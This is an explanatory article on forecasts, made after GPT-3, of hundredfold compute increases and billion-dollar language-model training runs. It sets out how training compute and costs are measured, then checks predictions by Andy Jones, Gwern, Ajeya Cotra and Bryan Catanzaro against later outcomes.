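# Forecasts of a rapid jump to billion-dollar training runs after GPT-3, and their outcome

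## GPT-3 and how the size and cost of a training run are measured

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published it in May 2020. Over the following months, several writers and engineers predicted that large firms, and perhaps governments, would soon train language models with a hundred to a thousand times as much computation, at costs of up to a billion dollars. Some expected this within months, others within a decade. Forecasters often did not distinguish between the size of a model, the computation used to train it, and the price of that computation. A model can be ten times larger without needing more computation to train, and the same computation can cost a fraction as much two years later. Checking the forecasts first requires measuring all three for GPT-3.

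### What GPT-3 could do, and why larger models looked worthwhile

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training to improve its predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 kept almost the same design, and that the increase in scale meant it could often pick up a task from a few examples placed before the question. Earlier models typically needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each task. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, against 68.0% for the previous best system. It scored 71.2% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, beating systems trained for that task. But on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it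 scored 29.9%, behind the 36.6% of a specially trained model with a sixteenth of its parameters.

The case for going further rested on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had trained a wide range of smaller models and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They found that multiplying the computation by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. With their exponent of 0.050, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 11%, and a hundred times by about a fifth. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, such a law is only a fit to the range that has been measured, so it might have failed at larger scale. GPT-3 extended the curve by two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw hardly any departure from it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay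 whose author had suspected that the curve was already bending, concluded that much larger models were possible and useful, and that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of commercial or military budgets. Several participants in a workshop on such models, recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), also expected the gains to continue well beyond GPT-3. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, was less impressed and told VentureBeat that the best analogy was an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper.

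### Counting the computation

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data. Unless stated otherwise, the term here means the final run, which produced the released model. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that the chips carry out during the run.

Kaplan and colleagues give a simple rule for estimating it. Each time a model reads a token, which is a word or part of a word, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that much arithmetic again. Two operations plus four makes six, for each parameter and each token:

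training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion and got 3.14 × 10^23. They left out the operations that relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which typically make up less than a tenth of the total. An error of that size hardly matters when forecasting hundredfold increases.

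Numbers with 23 zeros are awkward, so researchers in 2020 often used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a machine running at 10^15 operations per second would have needed about ten years.

The GPT-3 multiple of a run is its training compute divided by GPT-3's, which was 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. A run at 100 times GPT-3 uses 3.14 × 10^25 FLOP, or 364,000 petaflop/s-days. A run at 1,000 times GPT-3 uses 3.14 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.64 million petaflop/s-days.

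### Why the parameter count is a poor substitute

Press reports on new models tended to lead with the parameter count, but by the rule above, the compute a training run takes depends just as much on the amount of text. Brown and colleagues trained a smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the earlier model RoBERTa-Large. Both runs took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, because RoBERTa-Large was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 model on only 300 billion.

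The error can run in the other direction too. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a growing budget to put most of it into a larger model and only a little into more text: the best number of parameters, on their fits, grows as the 0.73 power of the computation. A hundredfold increase in computation then goes with a model about 29 times as large. Turned round, a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, trained according to the same advice, would need some 550 times its computation. (DeepMind researchers revised the advice in March 2022 in favour of smaller models and more text, which changes these figures again.)

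In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters does not determine how much computation each token takes. The model contains many interchangeable blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 150 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 experts of 25 billion parameters each, and each token passes through one expert. The model has 150 + 64 × 25 = 1,750 billion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but each token uses only 150 + 25 = 175 billion of them. Training it on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, the same as GPT-3, apart from the small amount of computation needed to choose experts. The model therefore has a parameter multiple of 10 and a GPT-3 multiple of 1.

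Less than a year after GPT-3, *Switch Transformers* (2021) presented a simplified mixture-of-experts design that made it possible to train models with up to trillions of parameters. Anyone who had forecast a jump in model size could have cited it as an early success, even though there was no comparable jump in computation.

### Four prices for one run

Money brings a further complication, because people who state the cost of a training run may mean any of four things.

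The simplest measure of a training run's cost is the cloud-rental cost, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting a chip for an hour. Outsiders can use this measure because they can look up the price, but it tends to overstate the expense for firms that own their chips or have negotiated a discount.

The amortised cost covers only the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculate that share by estimating that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value, or about 28%, each year as better chips appear. The amortised cost of a run that occupies a cluster for a month therefore includes only a small part of the cluster's price. Across the models they studied, costs calculated from rental prices were about twice as high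 on average.

The hardware purchase cost is the full price of the cluster used for the run, including servers and networking. A firm that does not rent a cluster needs this money before it can start the run, but it keeps the machines afterwards.

The development cost includes the final run and the experiments, failed attempts and staff behind it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They examined the development cost of four models and found that research staff made up 29–49% of it, counting company shares as pay.

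BLOOM, an openly available model of about GPT-3's size, shows how far the four measures can differ. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 1.16 million chip-hours and disclosed more about their spending than most laboratories do.

| Measure | BLOOM | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | $0.8 million | Loss of hardware value during the final run, plus electricity |
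| Cloud-rental cost | $2.0 million | The same chip-hours at rental prices |
| Development cost | $3 million | Computing grant, including smaller trial models but not staff |
| Hardware purchase cost | about $12 million | All 384 chips with servers and networking |

Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised and rental costs. The purchase cost can be calculated from their prices. A chip cost $15,000, and multiplying that by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives a little over $30,000 per chip. The cluster had 384 of these chips. The same run therefore cost less than $1 million or more than $10 million, depending on the measure. The gap is wider for GPT-4, whose amortised cost was $40 million and whose hardware cost $800 million.

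Two training runs provide some evidence of how accurate such estimates are. The final BLOOM run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it used about $1.2 million of the grant, an amount between the amortised and rental estimates. Meta's engineers, who trained OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour in their logbook, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated that run at $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortised. An outsider's estimate within a factor of two or three of the actual cost is reasonably accurate.

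### What GPT-3 cost

The most widely circulated cost estimate in 2020 came from Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud provider Lambda. Li assumed that a V100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used, performs 28 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single chip would take 355 years to perform 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. This estimate covers only the cloud rental for one run that succeeds on the first attempt. Doubling the assumed speed would halve the cost. Li called the calculation "extremely simplified" in TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a similar figure, about $5 million.

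VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 cost $12 million in computing credits, and NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* repeats the figure, crediting it only to "estimates". A reconstruction from late 2022 gives the figure better support. It started from rental prices, then adjusted for discounts and for the speed that chips reach in real use. It estimated that the final training run cost $12 million (90% interval $5–33 million) and that computation for the whole project, including trial and error, cost $49 million (interval $15–130 million).

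Two years later, Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at only $4 million. The twelvefold gap must come partly from the pricing method and partly from the allowance for experiments, since the 2022 reconstruction puts the cost of the project at four times that of the final run. Both figures are estimates, not OpenAI's records of what it paid. A reasonable working range for the final run at roughly market prices is $5–12 million, though the cost could have been much higher.

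At unchanged prices, a run with 100 times GPT-3's computation would cost $460 million if Li is right and $1.2 billion if GPT-3 cost $12 million, so forecasts of a hundredfold jump and of a billion-dollar run could easily be mistaken for each other. A run with 1,000 times the computation would cost $4.6–12 billion. But computation became cheaper. In the 2022 reconstruction, OPT-175B's final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of the figure for GPT-3, mainly because Meta used newer chips that did more computation per dollar. As computation gets cheaper, a forecast in dollars can remain unfulfilled for longer after the matching forecast in FLOP has come true.

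### What a forecast has to name

A forecast must specify what will grow before anyone can check it. A hundredfold increase is easier to reach in parameters than in training compute, because mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without a proportional increase in compute.

A forecast also needs a deadline and an event that the deadline applies to. Andy Jones's July 2020 forecast of projects a hundred times larger within months specifies neither. The choice of event can determine whether a forecast was correct. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so a prediction for the end of 2022 could be correct if it referred to the end of training but not if it referred to release.

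If the forecast is about money, the forecaster also has to state the kind of cost. At GPT-4's ratio of purchase price to amortised cost, a training run on hardware bought for $1 billion has an amortised cost of about $50 million.

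## Andy Jones's forecast of July 2020: a hundredfold jump within months

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, posted *Are We in an AI Overhang?* on the discussion forum LessWrong on 27 July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Jones (2020) used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build a transformative AI system but have not realised it. When somebody realises it, the resulting system is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that the world was in such a period. He thought developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, and that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at "Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months".

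Jones claimed that large firms could afford much larger training runs and that they would soon decide to pay for them. Nearly all of the forecast's numbers concern the first claim.

### The budgets

Jones started from an estimate that the computation for GPT-3 had cost $5 million, and guessed that labour had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. He rounded the combined $120 billion to $100 billion. He therefore considered it entirely plausible that a firm would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. He also pointed to Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, which was raising money in rounds of $2 billion for a product much further from the market.

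A budget of $1 billion is reasonable for a hundredfold project. At Jones's starting price, a hundred times GPT-3's computation would cost $500 million, and a hundred times its computation and labour together would cost $1.5 billion. For one firm with $40 billion a year to spend, $1 billion is 2.5% of the total. The comparison with Waymo is weaker, because a funding round pays for vehicles, staff and years of development, while a training run is a single experiment that may fail. But Waymo's funding does show that investors would put billions into an AI product that was not yet earning much.

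### What the computation would have cost

Besides multiplying the $5 million, Jones calculated a price per petaflop/s-day. He priced GPT-3's V100 chips at $10,000 each and assumed that each performed 30 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10^15 operations per second takes about 33 chips, which cost $333,000 to buy. Spread over a year, that is $913 a day, which he rounded to $1,000.

The $5 million figure probably comes from Li's rental estimate of $4.6 million. A year's rent for one V100 at Li's price is $13,140, so Jones's method gives a similar result only because he wrote off the whole chip within a year. If hardware loses about 28% of its value annually, as Cottier and colleagues later estimated, a $10,000 chip loses only $2,800 in its first year. Jones also left out servers, networking and electricity, which would have raised his figure.

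He then calculated a much lower price. He thought that Nvidia's contracts with cloud companies had raised the cost of computation about tenfold, and that the figure of 30 trillion operations per second left out the V100's tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. He instead used an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, at $1,000 and 125 trillion operations per second. Eight cards provide 10^15 operations per second for $8,000, or $22 a day over a year, which Jones rounded up to $25. The difference between his two prices comes from using a card that was ten times cheaper and a speed that was four times higher.

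A developer could not have expected the full benefit of either. Li noted that tensor cores make the V100 eight times faster in theory than its ordinary circuits do, but speed up language models at most fourfold in practice. That would be 56 trillion operations per second, less than twice the speed in Jones's first calculation. Li also noted that GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the largest memory on a single chip was 48 gigabytes. A developer must therefore split the model across many chips, which spend part of their time exchanging results. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching $25, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner, and he treated the price as a lower bound.

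The two prices give very different bills for the same computation:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 275 times GPT-3 | 1 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones concluded that technology investment could plausibly support a further 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the very near term. He described the upper end as "1000x", one zettaflop/s-day and $1 billion per model, but these figures do not all agree. A zettaflop/s-day is one million petaflop/s-days, which would cost $1 billion at $1,000 each but is only 275 times GPT-3's computation. A run 1,000 times as large as GPT-3's would cost $3.6 billion. Jones may have rounded GPT-3's computation down to 1,000 petaflop/s-days,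 which would make the three figures agree.

Earlier in the post, he had paired the same $1 billion with a hundredfold increase. At his lower price, it would buy about 11,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. The gap between these figures matters little to an argument about whether large firms had money to spare, but it makes the forecast hard to score.

The hundredfold run is still affordable at the corrected, higher price of $364 million, which is less than 1% of one firm's $40 billion. A thousandfold run would take 9%, a much larger commitment to a single model, though not an impossible one. Jones expected investors to pay for still larger models, up to perhaps $1 trillion, if that model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. He mentioned the Apollo programme as a precedent for spending by states. If the model was not obviously better, he hoped that progress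 would slow to the pace at which hardware had improved in the 2010s.

### Whether larger models would still improve

Jones listed seven possible limits besides money. One was that the scaling laws that had justified GPT-3 were due to break down, which would undermine the reason for training larger models.

Kaplan and colleagues had found that two of their own laws must eventually contradict each other. They advised using most of any added computation to train a larger model, so the amount of training text grows only as the 0.26 power of the computation. Ten times the computation requires only 1.8 times the text. Their law for computation predicts that the loss falls in proportion to the computation raised to the power −0.050. But the amount of text limits how low the loss can go, and when the text grows this slowly, that limit falls only as the power −0.03. Because the predicted loss falls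 faster than the limit, it must eventually reach the limit, and the law for computation cannot hold beyond that point.

They placed this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a model of 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens of text, and warned that these numbers could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. They also conjectured that a model of that scale might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case more computation would bring no further improvement.

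GPT-3 was already more than a third of the way to 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Even if the breakdown came at 100,000, the top of the range, a run 27 times as large as GPT-3's would reach it. The hundredfold run that Jones expected would go well past that point.

Jones noted, but did not resolve, the problem that the breakdown would come long before the available money ran out. He suggested that it might move if models read passages longer than the 1,024 tokens Kaplan and colleagues had used, but he thought it more likely that he had misunderstood something. When a reader remarked that GPT-3 was already close to the limit, Jones replied that he found it strange that nobody else had noticed. Another participant answered that GPT-3 still lay on the predicted curve and that the crossing might come as late as 10^6 petaflop/s-days, 275 times GPT-3's training compute. There was therefore no firm evidence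 that the gains would stop, but the measured trends did not guarantee that a hundredfold jump would repay its cost.

### Obstacles that would take longer than months

Jones doubted that anyone could quickly remove three of the remaining constraints. One was GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens at a time. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. A novel of 100,000 tokens is about 49 times as long as GPT-3's limit and would require about 2,400 times as many comparisons. Jones saw many plausible ways around the problem but thought that they might not be ready within months. The constraint limits what a model can be used for, but it would not have prevented a firm from training a much larger model on short passages.

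Networking is a more direct obstacle. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and Jones contrasted connecting 500 V100s with connecting 500,000. He said he did not know enough about distributed training to tell whether this was a sensible objection. He guessed that engineers could design algorithms to cope with slow connections, but that testing them might take longer than a few months. A reader suggested training a network of GPT-3's size 100 times and combining the answers, but that would not be a single run a hundred times as large.

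The supply of chips is the biggest problem for the forecast. Jones equated GPT-3's $5 million cost with running 500 V100s for a year, and put the price of those chips at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. He concluded that if several companies attempted a hundredfold increase, they could use up the supply, and that Nvidia would find it hard to raise production within months.

Jones's figures imply that one hundredfold run would require chips worth three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and one thousandfold run would require two and a half years' worth. Either run would then take a year. A firm that received all the chips on the day of the post would have finished training in July 2021. To finish a hundredfold run in three months, it would have needed four times as many chips, or a year's worth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Faster chips would reduce these numbers. But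 at the prices and speeds that Jones used for his main estimate, a jump "within months" was close to impossible even for a firm that had already decided to attempt it.

### Obstacles that Jones dismissed

Jones was not much worried about data. He reasoned that the amount of text should grow with the square root of computation, so a run with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would need about 10 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. This is close to the rate that Kaplan and colleagues gave for avoiding overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text instead of general patterns. Under their recipe for using computation efficiently, text grows with computation to the power of 0.26, so the same run would need only about six times as much text as GPT-3, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

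Jones thus set himself the harder of the two requirements. To meet it, he pointed out that the world's 130 million books contain more than 10 trillion words, and that books are only a small part of what people write. This shows that enough text exists, but not that a company could obtain it in digital form with the right to use it. Jones expected that gathering the text would not be difficult once a firm decided it was valuable.

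Jones next considered whether competition would give companies less reason to spend $1 billion. If many of them trained similar models, each would have to cut its prices, and profits would fall towards zero. A drug company can recover the cost of research through patents, but Jones saw no comparable protection for a trained model. He doubted that competition would matter soon, because people still ran so many systems that replacing those systems would provide enough income for several companies.

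Finally, Jones estimated the cost of using a model after training. GPT-3 needs about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity to write 100 pages. He assumed that the hardware costs five times as much as the electricity and arrived at 500 pages per dollar. Multiplying the cost by 1,000 gave him $2 a page, which he still thought very cheap compared with paying a person.

Here he confused a model's size with the computation used to train it. The cost of writing a page depends on the number of parameters. A developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice would use 1,000 times the training compute to train a model with about 155 times the parameters, so a page would cost about 30 cents. The mistake made his forecast look slightly less plausible than it was.

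### Why affordable did not mean imminent

After showing that the money existed, Jones wrote that the only thing missing was a change of attitude among technology executives. They had to stop regarding language processing as charming research with no immediate use, and start asking how many quarters it would take to turn a profit. But the available money doesn't indicate how soon executives would change their minds, and Jones argued only that they had good reason to, without giving evidence that any were about to.

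The deadline was also ambitious compared with the trend that Jones cited. He referred to a doubling time of 3.5 months for computation in AI and attributed most of that growth to rising investment. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 23 months at that rate, and a thousandfold increase takes almost three years. For a hundredfold project to arrive within a year, spending would have had to grow much faster than the trend.

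Several readers questioned whether large companies would act so quickly. One asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer design on which GPT-3 is based, had not already trained such a model. The essayist Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, answered that Google's laboratories did not share OpenAI's belief in scale. Another reader compared the situation with electric cars, saying that established carmakers had been slow to switch to them even though it had been easy for 15 years to conclude that they were the future. A third was not sure what Google would use GPT-3 for, or how many people there could approve even a $15 million project.

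Jones put the chance that Google had good reasons to wait at 30% or more, but argued that a firm would be foolish not to spend $1 billion on the remaining 70% chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. On those numbers the expected return is $700 billion, so even a much smaller chance would justify the spending. However, the calculation assumes that the first firm could keep most of the value, and Jones had just explained why competitors might prevent this. It also assumes that executives shared his view of the technology's value. Those who expected larger language models to remain a curiosity had no reason to accept either the 70% chance or the trillion-dollar figure.

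Jones called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious, immediate and transformative economic value, a view that was far from universal in July 2020. When a reader asked for evidence, he pointed to a collection of examples on LessWrong and to the website for OpenAI's test version. Another reader replied that most of the collected examples were impressive but had no commercial value, although a few on OpenAI's site might. After the technology news site Slashdot published Jones's opening paragraphs, one commenter described GPT-3 as glorified auto-correct. Another thought such models might be good enough to sort customers' emails, which is a real business use but unlikely to have persuaded a board to buy a quarter of a year's supply of Nvidia's chips.

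### The reassessment in 2021

About nine months after the post, a reader wrote that the forecast seemed mistaken, though "measured in months" was too vague to be sure. Some developers had announced models with many times GPT-3's parameters, including Google's Switch Transformer, but nobody had publicised a run that used close to 100 times GPT-3's computation.

Jones largely agreed. He now considered his post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions, because reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a "substantial chance" that someone would reveal a model ten times as large within 18 months, the longest period he thought "measured in months" could cover. He thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

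The new deadline is more precise than the old one, but Jones did not make clear when the 18 months began. If he was clarifying his original post, they run from July 2020 to late January 2022. If he was making a new forecast, they run from his reply, in about April 2021, to about October 2022. His wording supports either reading, and Google published PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, between the two deadlines. Jones also did not say whether "10x" referred to parameters or computation, but he was answering a complaint about computation, so he probably meant a training run of about 3.14 × 10^24 FLOP. He wrote "revealed", so the date of publication counts.

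Jones attributed his error partly to assuming that other people had reacted to GPT-3 much as he had. It had changed his expectations enormously, but he was an outlier. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it. If people who already worried about powerful AI had not responded as he did, there was even less reason to expect it of executives with other products to run.

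Jones wrote that he still believed in an overhang of several orders of magnitude, in the sense that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets. But he said that persuading the people who controlled those budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought, and that he was not unhappy about it.

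## Other forecasts of 2020 and 2021, from a few months to a decade

Jones thought that the largest technology firms could pay for a hundredfold increase and would do so within months. Most other forecasters after GPT-3 agreed that the firms could afford it, but disagreed about how soon anyone would spend the money. Some forecast a price in dollars, and others forecast a number of parameters.

### A hundredfold increase without an arms race

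Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI published GPT-3 and has added to it ever since, so the date of each passage matters. He expected developers to go on scaling, and by "100–1000×" rather than by a mere ten. He did not say there whether he meant parameters or computation, but elsewhere in the essay he worked out what a thousandfold increase in computation would do. He used the curve that OpenAI had fitted to the GPT-3 models:

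loss = 2.57 × (training compute in petaflop/s-days)^−0.048

GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute gives 1.24, an improvement of a little under 30%. Gwern said he did not know what new abilities such an improvement would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

Gwern's budget implies a much smaller step. He thought that scaling to trillions of parameters was possible and useful even if nobody found a cheaper method, and that it would take thousands of chips and perhaps $10–100 million. At his price of $5 million for GPT-3, that would buy 2 to 20 times GPT-3's computation. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, 20 times the computation goes with a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters, so even the top of his budget only just reaches the trillions. A model of 10 trillion parameters, the size at which he guessed that many language tests would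 be beaten, would need about 255 times GPT-3's computation and cost $1.3 billion. The run he described at 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would cost $500 million to $5 billion, so a trillion-parameter model trained for $50 million would fit his budget but fall short of that run by a factor of ten or more.

In a footnote, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person in predicting text, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which would cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If the computation in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that level in 2027. If developers instead waited while better chips and methods halved the price every 16 months, the same result would cost about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and thought the 2027 date was a good reason to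 expect the trend in computation to break soon.

He was much more doubtful that other organisations would join in. In the essay's introduction, he thought it unlikely that many of them would change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He wrote that sentence after May 2020, because it mentions the public's reaction once OpenAI had let outsiders try GPT-3. In the main text, he left open whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", though he doubted that Google's laboratories would. In an update of 26 October 2020, he noted that no new model had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3.

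Gwern had also asked whether GPT-3 would start a race in which people casually discussed models 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data. Training compute is proportional to model size times data, so such models would need 10,000 times the computation. In October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". He wrote it with hindsight, so it isn't evidence of what he expected in 2020.

### A billion dollars by about 2025

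In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report, the subject of an interview in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), uses a probabilistic model. The model first estimates how much computation such a system might need, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of the human brain. It then estimates when a developer could afford that much, using forecasts of the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods and the largest sum anyone would spend on one run.

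Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's assumptions about spending. Cotra put the computing cost of the most expensive training run at $1 billion in 2025, with $300 million as a conservative alternative. She thought that companies such as Google had the resources, and that excitement about deep learning was strong enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced promising research but hardly any revenue. Spending would have to double about every six months, which she considered consistent with recent growth.

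Cotra forecast when developers would finish training runs, and she expected a delay before anyone published the results. She guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models, at a cost of $2–8 million, with 2 to 8 times the computation of AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so her guess implies that the largest secret runs used from slightly less computation than GPT-3 to three times as much.

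Cotra also thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. At the price she used for AlphaStar, those sums would buy about 8 and 33 times GPT-3's computation. Her forecast covered many decades and she is rarely counted among those who predicted a sudden jump, but she expected the larger increase within about a year and a half of GPT-3.

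If spending had kept quadrupling every year after that, it would have reached $1 billion in late 2023. Her assumption for 2025 therefore allows for a considerable slowdown or a late start.

Cotra's 2020 model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a billion-dollar run would use about 1,300 times as much computation as GPT-3. In 2022 she corrected that figure. Newer chips did two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Her new figure was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the old one, so $1 billion would buy 12,000 times GPT-3's computation. She had also become slightly less confident in her spending forecast, because the shares of technology companies had fallen sharply.

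For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that a company had already spent $1 billion on one run and now saw a chance to train a transformative model. The largest technology companies each held $50–100 billion or more in cash, and their market value was about ten times as much. She thought such a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value, or $100–500 billion, and could then spend hundreds of billions on the project by 2040. But salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling roughly every two years, much slower than the growth she expected before 2025.

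She capped the growth at 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president for applied deep learning research, also arrived at $1 billion, but he reasoned from what a model might earn. In *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, published in the trade publication The Next Platform, he called it entirely possible that within five years a company would spend $1 billion on computing time to train a single language model. He thought one model might be worth several billion dollars, because language models were adaptable and their abilities had risen so closely with their size. The article describes Nvidia's Selene as the world's fifth-ranked supercomputer,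 a position it held from November 2020 to June 2021, so the five years end between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. Nvidia would have sold the chips for such a run, which gave Catanzaro inside knowledge of demand and a reason to talk it up.

The article then estimates how much equipment $1 billion would buy. Selene originally consisted of 280 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each. The servers cost $199,000 each, or $55.7 million in total. If networking accounts for 15% of a supercomputer's price and storage for 20%, the whole machine costs about $85 million. Renting the same capacity from Amazon for three years costs almost exactly as much with an advance commitment, and $241 million at the hourly rate. A billion dollars would buy 12 Selenes at the original size, or 6 after Nvidia doubled the machine's size.

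This calculation changes the forecast, because Catanzaro spoke of $1 billion in computing time for one model, while the article's $1 billion buys machines that a company would use for three years of training and retraining. The difference is large and can be calculated from Catanzaro's own measurements. NVIDIA reported that 3,072 A100s had sustained 502 × 10^15 operations per second on a model of GPT-3's type. If 12 of the original Selenes, with 26,880 chips in total, worked at that speed per chip for three years, they would perform 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1,300 times GPT-3's training compute, which is close to what Cotra's first assumptions imply. In three months they would reach 110 times GPT-3, and the hardware would lose only about $80 million in value. To use $1 billion of computing time in three months, a company would need some 320,000 chips, which would cost about $12 billion to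 buy.

One reader of the article expected that gathering and filtering text would hold developers back before computation did, because larger models need more data.

### From 100 trillion to a quadrillion parameters

In September 2021 Catanzaro made a bolder forecast in a talk at the AI Hardware Summit. According to AIwire's *How Nvidia Sees ‘Reasoning’ Emerging in Natural Language Processing*, he said the complexity of language models was doubling every two months and predicted, "We are on track to have 100 trillion parameters, single models, by 2023." He again mentioned training costs of up to $1 billion, and said a company could justify such a model only if the model reinvented the whole company and was useful in many contexts.

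A model with 100 trillion parameters is 571 times the size of GPT-3. Reaching that size takes just over nine doublings, or about 18 months at Catanzaro's rate, so his deadline follows from his trend. But he extrapolated the trend without accounting for the computation that training would require. Training a dense model of this size, in which every token uses every parameter, on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's 3,072 chips would need more than 11 years to do this at the speed Catanzaro reported in the same talk. If GPT-3 cost $5–12 million to train, the run would cost about $3–7 billion. If the developer also added text as Kaplan and colleagues advised, the run would take about 6,000 times GPT-3's computation and cost $30–70 billion.

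People who discussed Catanzaro's forecast online in 2021 concluded that it was more believable if he meant mixture-of-experts models. They traced the 100 trillion figure to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. One of them pointed out that every trillion-parameter model so far had been either a mixture of experts or a recommendation system. Much of a recommendation system is a huge table with an entry for every user and product. This participant thought a 100-trillion-parameter model was plausible but not very interesting if the forecast meant models like these.

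The discussion had begun with a still larger forecast, a model with a quadrillion (10^15) parameters by 2023. Another participant replied that there was "just no way", arguing that such a model would have nearly four orders of magnitude more parameters than GPT-3. Its developers would also train it for longer, so the run would need about a million times GPT-3's computation and cost trillions of dollars. Even if chips and methods became a thousand times cheaper by 2023, which the participant strongly doubted, the run would still cost around $10 billion. The participant added that nobody had a large enough computing cluster.

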